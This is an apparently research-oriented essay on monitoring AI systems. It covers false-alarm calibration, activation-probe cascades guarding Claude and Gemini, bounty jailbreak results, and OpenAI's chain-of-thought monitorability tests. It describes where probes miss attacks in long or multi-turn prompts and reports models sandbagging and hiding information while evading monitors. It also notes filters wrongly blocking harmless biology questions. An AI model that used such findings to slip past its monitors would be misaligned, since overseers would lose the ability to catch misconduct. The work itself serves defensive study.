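A false-alarm rate measured per check can be misleading if a monitor checks the same task several times. If each check of a safe task has a probability *p* of raising a false alarm, the probability that it stays quiet is 1 − *p*. If *n* checks are independent, the probability that they all stay quiet is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

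With *p* = 5%, the rate for the whole task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, after ten checks and 64% after twenty. To keep it at 5% with ten checks, an operator would need a rate of about 0.5% per check.

Real checks are seldom independent, because an odd phrase can raise the score every time the monitor encounters it. If ten checks each raise false alarms on 5% of safe tasks, the share of safe tasks with at least one false alarm can range from 5%, if the alarms all fall on the same tasks, to 50%, if they never overlap. An operator can't work out where a system will fall in this range from results for individual checks. If a probe scores each of the 239 sentences in a long chain of thought, even a 1% false-alarm rate per check would produce a false alarm in 91% of safe cases if the checks were independent.

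An operator can avoid estimating the dependence by setting the threshold on the highest scores from each safe task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a single answer, which counts as flagged if any step crosses the threshold. In the paper's experiments on maths problems, this simple rule detected wrong solutions after about half of the text. More complicated methods detected slightly more of them, but later.

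Gao applied this approach to AgentDojo, where the agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt, and as a detection if it flagged any unsafe one. This suits a system that retries tasks. With one attempt per case and a new threshold, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts. With more attempts, an unsafe action is more likely to occur, but a safe attempt is also more likely to score highly, which raises the threshold.

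In the audit's most striking result, a secondary probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget. The AUROC measured how well the probe ranked individual attempts, while recall counted whole cases. Gao leaves this probe out of a chart of AUROC against recall for that reason. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing attempts with cases.

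Gao officially classes the test as having insufficient support because it included 38 unsafe cases, short of the planned minimum of 40. Two more cases would hardly have changed the conclusion, since a monitor with a true catch rate above about 9% would be unlikely to miss 38 in a row. But the test covered only one kind of attack, so it can't show that probes generally fail on agents.

### Why 59 safe cases are the minimum

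Suppose an operator collects *m* independent safe cases and sets the threshold at their highest score, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. Let *L* be the score that 5% of all safe cases exceed. If the threshold is below *L*, more than 5% of future safe cases will raise false alarms.

This happens only if all *m* calibration cases score below *L*. Each has a 95% chance of doing so, so the probability for all of them is 0.95ᵐ. To have 95% confidence in the threshold, the operator needs

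0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so *m* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

With 58 cases the risk is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. Using a different observed score as the threshold cannot reduce the number needed, because every other calibration score is lower. For a 10% limit the minimum is 29. ST-WebAgentBench provided only 23 suitable cases, so Gao's procedure set the threshold to infinity. The false-alarm rate was zero only because this setting prevented the monitor from raising any alarms.

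The rule predates language-model monitoring. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the same minimum of 59 cases, but the medical dataset it examines has only 31 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer. The paper's recommended method needs fewer cases because it makes assumptions about how the data are distributed.

If operators simply choose the threshold that 5% of the calibration cases exceed, there is a roughly even chance that the true rate is above 5%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns against this practice because the true rate can be much higher than the observed one.

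A weaker guarantee requires less data. Schirmer and colleagues describe a method that keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit on average over possible calibration sets, and their formula implies that a 5% limit requires at least 19 safe cases. Some individual thresholds will still give a false-alarm rate above the limit, so an operator who will calibrate only once may want the stronger guarantee.

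That guarantee lowers recall. If the threshold is the highest of 69 safe scores, as it was for the high-stakes task, the expected false-alarm rate is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. This is why Gao's monitors stayed so far below their 5% limit on that task. With at least 93 safe scores, the operator can use the second-highest as the threshold, and larger samples allow even lower thresholds. The refusal task had 372 safe scores, so Gao could use the twelfth-highest.

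More calibration data won't help much if safe and unsafe scores overlap. Gao used more of a fixed supply of data to calibrate the refusal monitor, but its recall still fell short of the requirement. The 59 cases limit false alarms but can't be used to estimate how many unsafe cases the monitor will catch, because that requires unsafe examples.

### When the threshold meets new data

The calculation also assumes that future safe cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. This assumption appears to have failed on AgentDojo at the 10% budget. The activation monitor's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, so its expected false-alarm rate was about 5%. On the test, the monitor flagged 14 of 75 safe cases, or 18.7%. If both groups had come from the same population, the probability of at least 14 false alarms would have been 0.17%.

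Both groups had the same model and software but different user tasks. At the 5% budget, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks involving Slack, a workplace chat service, so its false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. A company could meet its overall budget and still interrupt one group of users far more often than the rest.

Tehabsim and colleagues found the same problem with larger samples. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions, then applied them to real users' prompts. The linear probe's false-alarm rate was 12–20% on one collection of real prompts and 15–26% on another, depending on the model. Calibrating on real prompts brought the rate much closer to 5%, but the probe's average recall of attacks fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The original thresholds had inflated recall by allowing too many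 false alarms.

Probes also perform worse when moved to a different model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses a method that makes activations from different models more comparable. On one set of harmful and harmless exchanges, recall at a 10% false-alarm rate was 82% when the probe stayed on the same model and 55% after a simple transfer. Choosing the settings with data from several source models raised recall after transfer to about 64%. Transfer reduced recall at this false-alarm rate more than it reduced AUROC.

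| Problem | Example in Gao's audit | Effect of more calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| Too few safe cases to set a threshold | ST-WebAgentBench had 23 cases and needed 59 for a 5% limit | Solves the problem if the cases are independent |
| Safe and unsafe scores overlap near the threshold | The refusal monitors caught 72% of cases at most with a 5% budget | Allows a less cautious threshold but doesn't separate the scores |
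| The threshold doesn't carry over | AgentDojo produced 18.7–20% false alarms with a 10% budget | Helps only if the new cases resemble those the monitor will meet in use |

Fixing overlapping scores requires a better monitor, and examples from the intended setting can help train one. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by adding as few as 32 such examples to the training data, and with more examples the probes beat the best prompted monitor. But only 16 of the 32 were safe cases, and the probe had already trained on them. An operator who wanted to certify the new probe at a 5% false-alarm rate would need another 59 safe cases.

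### What activations can add to the text

When a fixed model reads a text, its activations are completely determined by that text. If *O* is everything the model has read, *A* its activations and *Y* the outcome to predict, then *A* = *f*(*O*), and

*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0

Anyone who has the text could in principle run the model on it and calculate the activations, so the activations add no information about the outcome beyond what is in the text. An ideal monitor that read the text could therefore do at least as well as any probe.

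Monitors have limited computing power and training data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) compares this limitation to intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages without being able to decrypt them. The messages contain the opponent's plans, but the interceptor learns nothing from them. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about language, since a classifier can learn more easily from a network's representation of a text than from counts of its words. A large model has already interpreted much of a conversation, and a probe can reuse that interpretation with very little extra computation.

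Adding activations helped less when the text monitor also used a language model's predictions. On the high-stakes task, Gao's text monitor used only simple features of the wording, and adding activations raised recall at the 5% budget by 26 percentage points. For refusals, the text monitor also had predictions from a language model twice the size of the largest one being monitored, and the gain was 11 points. On AgentDojo, where the text monitor had similar help, activations added nothing, and at the 10% budget the text and combined monitors flagged the same unsafe cases. These were different tasks, so the trend could be a coincidence.

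Other comparisons of probes with text monitoring are also mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several studies in which probes matched or beat text monitors, but also one in which an AI agent auditing a model for hidden problems got no measurable help from access to the model's internals. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether activations can do more than let detection use less compute, by revealing something important that the text can't.

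The limit applies only if the model is fixed and the monitor has all the text the model has processed. If a system prompt or chain of thought is hidden from the monitor, activations could provide new information. Activations could also help when the task is to tell which of two models produced a text, as in Hollinsworth and colleagues' hidden-goal experiment, because two networks can produce different activations from identical text.

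## Blocking dangerous requests: probes as a first screen in Claude and Gemini

Anthropic and Google use activation probes to help decide whether Claude and Gemini may answer a user. This is gating, because an alarm can stop an answer that someone is waiting for. Both companies described their designs in papers published in January 2026. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on requests for help with cyber attacks. Both designs are cascades with a probe as the first stage.

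### From request to refusal

While Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes a conversation, Anthropic's probe takes the activations from every layer, joins them into one long list and computes a score for each token. It scores the user's request and then the answer as Claude writes it, which together make up an "exchange". A running average smooths the scores:

new average = *α* × latest score + (1 − *α*) × old average

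The constant *α* sets how quickly earlier tokens lose weight in the average. The system needs to store only one number between tokens, however long the conversation is.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by training Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, for the task. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

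The probe can't block anything by itself. If the final score is too high, the system refuses the request or cuts off the answer. Otherwise, Claude responds as usual.

Such a probe is hard to train because the labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge unfinished ones. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to ask about a weapon, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Anthropic instead weighted the error at each token in proportion to exp(*z*), where *z* is the smoothed score there, so a token with a score of +3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Calling the opening harmless then adds very little to the training loss, while a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot. This weighting suits a screen that ends the answer after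 a single alarm.

Google's probe uses only the prompt's activations, from one layer about halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small neural network transforms the activations at each token. The probe then computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, with learned weights like those of the attention probe in the high-stakes study, and keeps the highest average.

The Gemini cascade compares the probe's score with two thresholds. It lets a prompt through if the score is below the lower one, treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and has a copy of Gemini decide if the score is in between. The probe can therefore flag a prompt on its own, and no second monitor checks its most confident mistakes. Kramár and colleagues say only that Google can respond to a flagged prompt with some countermeasure instead of continuing with the answer.

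| | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | All layers | One middle layer |
| Text covered | Request and answer | Request only |
| Domain | CBRN weapons | Cyber offence |
| Combining token scores | Running average | Highest ten-token average |
| When the language model steps in | Probe score above a threshold | Probe score between two thresholds |

In Anthropic's test on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and more succeeded as the researchers removed layers. Kramár and colleagues did not test an all-layer probe. Using one layer let them save the activations to disk and try new designs quickly. Anthropic had far more activations and found it faster to recompute them each time.

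A system that checks only the prompt can act before the model writes anything, but some requests look harmful only once the answer begins. When Anthropic replaced separate checks on requests and answers with a single classifier that checked both together, the rate of serious failures in human testing fell by more than half. This took 50% more compute, so Anthropic then turned to cascades. OpenAI also layers its monitors, with a first classifier that takes little compute and only detects whether a conversation is about biology.

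The difference in domain makes it hard to say which design is better. Kramár and colleagues had a harder classification task, because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them, and both kinds of question resemble ordinary programming.

### What a cascade costs per exchange

If the first stage costs *p*, the second stage costs *c*, and the system escalates a share *f* of exchanges, then

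average cost per exchange = *p* + *f* × *c*

For a linear probe, *p* is close to zero, even if the probe covers every layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 1/21,000 of the compute of a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

In the table, one run of the second stage counts as 1 unit of compute. The first stage of Anthropic's earlier cascade was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage.

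| Cascade | First stage | Share escalated | Average cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, small language model first | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Anthropic, probe first | about 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |
| Gemini, main results | under 0.0001 | 8% | 0.08 |
| Gemini, appendix | under 0.0001 | 3% | 0.03 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 7.9, which matches the eightfold reduction in compute Anthropic reports. Escalating fewer exchanges helped, but most of the reduction came from the first stage, which had used 77% of the earlier cascade's compute.

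Anthropic's 2025 system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The new system uses 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design, which would add about 0.8% (3.5% of 23.7%). This agrees with the roughly 1% that *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports for traffic on Claude Opus 4. The same screen would add a larger percentage for a model that needs less compute to run.

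The two Gemini rows describe the same setting, and Kramár and colleagues don't explain why the shares differ. Their introduction also reports a cascade that made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. All of these figures imply at least a twelvefold saving. But the researchers measured the shares on test sets full of attacks and difficult cases, so the share of live traffic that is escalated could be quite different. The formula also assumes that escalated prompts have average length. If the probe is most often unsure about long prompts, the real cost will be higher.

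### Refusals in ordinary use

Anthropic ran its system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, scoring real exchanges without acting on the scores. The system would have refused 0.05% of them. Per million exchanges, the probe would have escalated 55,000 to the second stage, which would have refused 500 and cleared the other 99% or so. Anthropic doesn't report what share of the refused exchanges were dangerous, but the false-alarm rate can hardly be above 0.05%. The strictest false-alarm limit in Gao's audit was 5%.

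Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its first system. The 0.38% figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which measured extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic rebuilt the old design for the new study, and the rebuilt version refused 0.073% of live traffic. The drop from that rate is about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

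Most refusals could still be mistakes. If ten exchanges in a million were dangerous and the system stopped all ten, 490 of its 500 refusals would be wrong. For the system to do more good than harm, stopping one dangerous exchange would have to do more than 49 times as much good as one wrong refusal does harm. Blocking help with a weapon that could kill thousands easily meets that condition.

The probe chosen for Gemini raised false alarms on 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about security, and it missed 8.6% of short attacks. An alarm was therefore about 130 times as likely on a short attack as on a short ordinary prompt, but less than 14 times as likely as on a harmless security question.

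These rates partly reflect a choice of threshold. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. In an earlier version they counted it as fifty times as bad, and the same design then had a false-alarm rate of 0.2% but missed 17% of short attacks.

### Hostile users

Anthropic offered testers up to $35,000 to get past its safeguards. It counted a failure as serious if a single method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

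| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade, small language model first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade, probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last row has the lowest failure rate, but that rate is based on a single failure. If the true rate were the same as in the middle rows, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.75 failures on average, and there would be one or none about 48% of the time. At the old design's rate, that would still happen about 12% of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they weren't, and Anthropic also changed the guarded model, the questions and the rewards between rounds. The result is good evidence that the system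 using less compute holds up about as well as those using more, but weak evidence that it holds up better.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme had found such a method for the previous cascade either, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort.

Google's results against hostile users were worse. The chosen probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known methods and 42% of a set that another AI model had written to get past monitors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the monitor, missed 8.7% and 21% respectively. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1.4%, because Anthropic counted an attack as successful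 only if Claude also gave a harmful answer, while most of Google's tests counted every attack prompt that the monitor missed.

### From short prompts to very long ones

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, mostly around 900,000 tokens, in which an attack might occupy only a few lines. This tests stability in the sense used earlier, because the request and the threshold stay the same and only the surrounding text changes.

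| Monitor | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Chosen probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
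| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

On short prompts all seven monitors look usable. On long ones, the first two miss nearly everything and the fourth flags nearly everything.

Taking the mean score across all tokens dilutes a short attack in a long prompt. If 100 attack tokens score +10 and the other 900,000 tokens score −1, the mean is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack. An attention probe can resist this by giving some tokens more weight, but the weight needed grows with the length of the prompt. For the 100 attack tokens to supply half the total weight, each must count nine times as much as an ordinary token when there are 900 others, and 9,000 times as much when there are 900,000. Training on short prompts never required such large differences in weight.

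Taking the highest single-token score avoids dilution, but each check is another chance of a false alarm, and here there can be as many as 900,000 checks. As a compromise, the chosen probe uses the highest ten-token average, so a single stray token can't raise the score much and harmless text elsewhere doesn't lower it.

Training on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive, mainly because the activations no longer fit in the memory of the chips. The team also tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly writes and improves programs. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long ordinary prompts. AlphaEvolve received some feedback from long examples during the search, so this was not purely a test on unfamiliar data.

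The chosen probe's result also calls for caution, because the researchers picked it after comparing designs on the test data, which tends to make the best design look better than it is. Judging from the percentages, the test contained only 231 long attacks, and this probe missed seven of them. Still, a fall in the miss rate from 88% to 3% is far too large for chance or selection to explain.

The repair fixed only the problem with length. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included a few such conversations. The Gemini team concluded that probes need both a better design and more varied training data.

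Anthropic published no separate results for very long conversations, and its comparison of probes cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. Its system uses a running average, as did the probe that wrongly flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts in Google's test. Google's probe used one layer and was trained differently, so that figure doesn't apply to Anthropic's system, but an operator using running averages would be wise to check the false-alarm rate separately for long inputs.

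### Changes since January 2026

Anthropic has changed its filters considerably. When it launched a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests went to a weaker model, with a visible notice. For requests about building advanced AI, Anthropic at first weakened Fable's answers without telling the user. It dropped the secrecy after an outcry, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

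A false alarm does less harm when the flagged request goes to a weaker model, because the user still gets an answer. This lets an operator set a lower threshold for flagging requests, but Anthropic had set it so low that it frustrated many people who asked harmless questions. In August it rewrote the rules that define forbidden content and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses more of them than before. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed off limits.

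According to Anthropic's help pages, Fable 5 users can now turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model.

The two-stage design is now also used to screen for cyber offence. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, says that Claude Opus 5 has a probe on all traffic, with a trained language model as the second stage. Anthropic moved the boundary of what it blocks here too. It says Opus 5 may look for weaknesses in source code, which defenders often need to do, but not in compiled programs. A change like this removes false alarms without making the detector better at telling cases apart.

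Two failures had little to do with average error rates. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that Anthropic temporarily blocked Fable 5 after Amazon found a way around its cyber protections. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported an 11-month gap in coverage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* had warned that faults in the surrounding software can make a good classifier ineffective, and recommended testing the system end to end.

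A flag can also have consequences after the conversation ends. In May, a biology classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application to make a virus more transmissible. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes this and other cases. Anthropic responded to such cases by banning accounts or limiting them to older models.

Google seems to have published nothing about its probes since the January paper. According to that paper, its findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but it is unclear how closely those probes resemble the ones tested.

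### Why the results may not carry over to a model's own misconduct

Both systems look for misuse by the user rather than misbehaviour by the model, and the company has decided in advance what to forbid. Anthropic can write its rules down, generate training examples from them, and pay people to produce attacks. Google had security experts label its short attacks, and it trained on about 1,900 of them. Nobody can draw up a similar list of the ways a coding agent might cheat, because whether an act such as editing a test file counts as misconduct depends on the reason for it. Examples are also scarce, so researchers often have to build misbehaving models, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, and hope that real cases look similar.

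A hostile user controls only the text. The model that processes it has no reason to disguise its activations, and neither Anthropic nor Google describes training its model against the probe. When the monitor is checking for misconduct by the model itself, the same network produces both the misconduct and the evidence of it. Training can then weaken that evidence without any intent to conceal it, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments with penalties based on a probe.

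A monitor that checks only requests would be of little use against such misconduct, because the request may be innocent. Anthropic's probe also checks the answer, but it was trained to detect dangerous knowledge about weapons, not deceit or sabotage. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) in separate sections.

Measuring failure is harder too. Anthropic's testers knew which eight questions they had to get answered, so a success was easy to recognise. A developer looking for sabotage doesn't know what the model might attempt and can't count the cases that go undetected. The response to an alarm would also have to be different, because a weaker model can answer a flagged question but can't easily take over from an agent that has already changed half the records in a database.

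The engineering is more likely to transfer. The cost formula is the same whatever the probe looks for. An agent's record of its work can also run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which can dilute the signal from a single incriminating step as easily as a software project dilutes the signal from a few hostile lines.

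## From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra: measuring whether the signal lasts

Probes like those in Claude and Gemini screen for requests that a company has forbidden. To catch misconduct by the model itself, developers still rely heavily on its written reasoning, so they need to know whether that reasoning stays informative from one model to the next. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests to measure this in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Most leading reasoning models did fairly well, but in September 2026 the same tests showed a clear decline for GPT-6 Astra.

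### Three kinds of test

In each test, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. The monitor may see only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or both. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), describes 13 evaluations across 24 test environments.

In intervention tests, researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Process tests use problems with few valid solutions. If only certain theorems will solve a maths problem, the monitor has to identify which of them the model used. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict something measurable about the output, such as whether a program passes its tests by cheating.

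The main score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which also uses it, gives the formula as the product of two rates:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags cases at random scores at most 0.25.

The score ignores the base rate, so it is a poor guide to how many alarms will be real. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.81, and so does one with 82% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, but their likelihood ratios are 9 and 82.

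Intervention tests need a more complicated version, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Recall is the share of answers that the monitor attributes to the hint, divided by the smallest share that the hint must have caused. Bürger and colleagues also applied this measure to their medical tasks. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that OpenAI's score multiplies this recall by the geometric mean of two rates at which the monitor correctly does not attribute an answer to the hint, one for runs without the hint and one for runs with it. If recall were 75% and those two rates were 95% and 85%, the score would be 0.75 × √(0.95 × 0.85), or about 0.67.

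Process tests measure only recall. They count only correct answers, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model tried a known method and made a mistake.

### Longer reasoning, more training, bigger models

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Monitorability was very low in a test of sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), which was the main exception to the good results.

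Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, as one would expect if each extra sentence is another chance to mention the relevant fact. OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. The model's reasoning about these questions often gave the monitor more useful information, especially if the first chain of thought had been short. Its answers to them helped less than this reasoning did.

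Reinforcement learning seemed to do little harm to monitorability. OpenAI measured monitorability during two of its large training runs, and it rose early on and then changed little. OpenAI warned that two runs were not much evidence and that much larger ones might turn out differently.

Model size mattered more. A larger network does more computation for each token, so it may need to write less. OpenAI tested this with a family of models whose initial compute varied by a factor of 100. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing and slight loss of ability from using the smaller model a "monitorability tax", a term it also uses for what is given up by leaving reasoning unpolished. The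 size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one medium-sized model was well off the trend.

### Problems with the suite

Intervention tests work only if the hint has a strong effect. If a hint raised the share of runs that chose option B from 20% to just 21%, a monitor could achieve perfect recall by flagging one B answer in 21. The suite therefore drops questions on which the effect is weak. When outside researchers ran the released tests on three open models, on average only 16–24% of questions remained from two hard sets of maths and science questions, and 3–5% from a third set. The remaining questions also differ between models, so two models may in effect have been given different tests.

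The suite's coding test also mislabels some honest solutions as cheating. It requires a program far shorter or faster than a reference solution, which is meant to make honest success impossible, and counts any program that passes as a cheat. For one problem the reference solution was 1,317 characters long and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, wrote a genuine solution in 93. In the version that combined a time limit with an instruction not to cheat, 14 of 125 attempts passed, and all 14 were genuine. A monitor that correctly classified these solutions as honest would score lower. With the length limits, models sometimes treated an absurd requirement as a typo and edited it. When the researchers counted only hacks for which the model had no good reason, the monitor's score rose by about 17 percentage points.

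The same researchers argued that only outcome-property tests measure whether a monitor can catch misconduct, while intervention tests measure how well a model communicates what influenced it and process tests measure how fully it writes out its steps. This seems a fair objection to averaging all three into one number. But a monitor ought to also catch the influence of a patient's sex on a diagnosis, and only the suite's intervention tests are designed to find it.

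The score also depends on the monitor, although *Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as a property of the model alone. When OpenAI had different monitors read the same GPT-5 Thinking outputs, the more capable monitors generally did better, as did those that reasoned for longer. Comparing two models therefore requires using the same monitor for both.

OpenAI noted that models might recognise the tests and that better-behaved models would provide fewer examples of misconduct to detect. It now withholds an outcome-property result if a test produced fewer than three positive cases.

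### A model's control over its own reasoning

The suite measures how much models reveal under ordinary conditions. To hide something, a model would need to control what it writes in its chain of thought. CoT controllability is a model's ability to do this when instructed, for example by reasoning only in lowercase letters or without certain words. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply with the instruction.

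In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported control scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for 13 models on a suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Models often wrote that they were breaking an instruction and then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised control only slightly.

Larger models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small open model, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during training. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to threaten monitoring for now. It admitted that it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low, and promised to report the measure for future models.

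Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a very different result. (A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a new model.) Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the shares that complied were:

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI compared chains of similar length because short ones are easier to control. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction. The comparison may understate the change because Astra usually writes less than Sol and can probably fit more reasoning into the same number of tokens.

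High controllability doesn't always mean low monitorability, because a model that can write its chain of thought in lowercase when instructed can't necessarily hide a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and on the monitorability test. A rise in controllability is an early warning that chains of thought may be becoming less reliable to monitor, and a reason to test whether monitors still work, as OpenAI did.

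### Reasoning, actions or both

In the ordinary tests, nobody asked Astra to hide anything. GPT-5.6 Sol served as the monitor for both models. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths when the monitor was given only the reasoning, and it also scored lower when the monitor was given everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor was given only actions and answers. Access to the reasoning still helped considerably, but its advantage over actions alone had shrunk.

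Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. On three tests, including the coding one, the gap largely closed when both models wrote at length. At the medium reasoning setting, where Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, Astra did worse on almost every test. An operator who knows only the average score could therefore badly misjudge a model running at a low setting.

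Length doesn't fully explain why Astra is harder to monitor. It remained so even when it wrote more, both on a test of destructive actions and on one in which a patient's opinion could sway a medical answer. In the medical test, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Bürger and colleagues found much the same in a far smaller model.

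Astra's higher action-only scores only partly reflect better behaviour. On two tests, its final answers acknowledged the added information more often, which is a real improvement. On another, both models hid confidential figures in their output, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less skilfully. OpenAI found no sign that it was less inclined to hide them. A fourth difference came mostly from two cases in which the monitor had misread Sol's long reasoning.

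OpenAI also tested what happened when Astra had a reason to evade the monitor. In one test, it told the model to attack a planted target that was off limits. In others, it told the model to deliberately underperform ("sandbag") on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge or on software tasks. A developer might wrongly conclude from a sandbagged test that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

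| Test | What the model was told about monitoring | Recall, reasoning only | Recall, reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted target | Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Planted target | A monitor reads its reasoning | Substantially lower | 100% |
| Planted target | Avoid detection | Lower still | 100% |
| Sandbagging, dangerous knowledge | Avoid detection | Under 11% | Close to 0% |
| Sandbagging, software tasks | Avoid detection | 0% | 2.1% |

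The last column combines different systems. It is a monitor with a full view of the session for the planted target, and the first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice for sandbagging.

A monitor can catch an attack on a server from the model's actions, even if the model writes nothing, but a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. This probably explains much of the difference between the two halves of the table. In a separate sabotage test, Astra almost never evaded a monitor that had a full view and was tuned to catch as much as possible. OpenAI's working system did less well and sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority that pages the security team.

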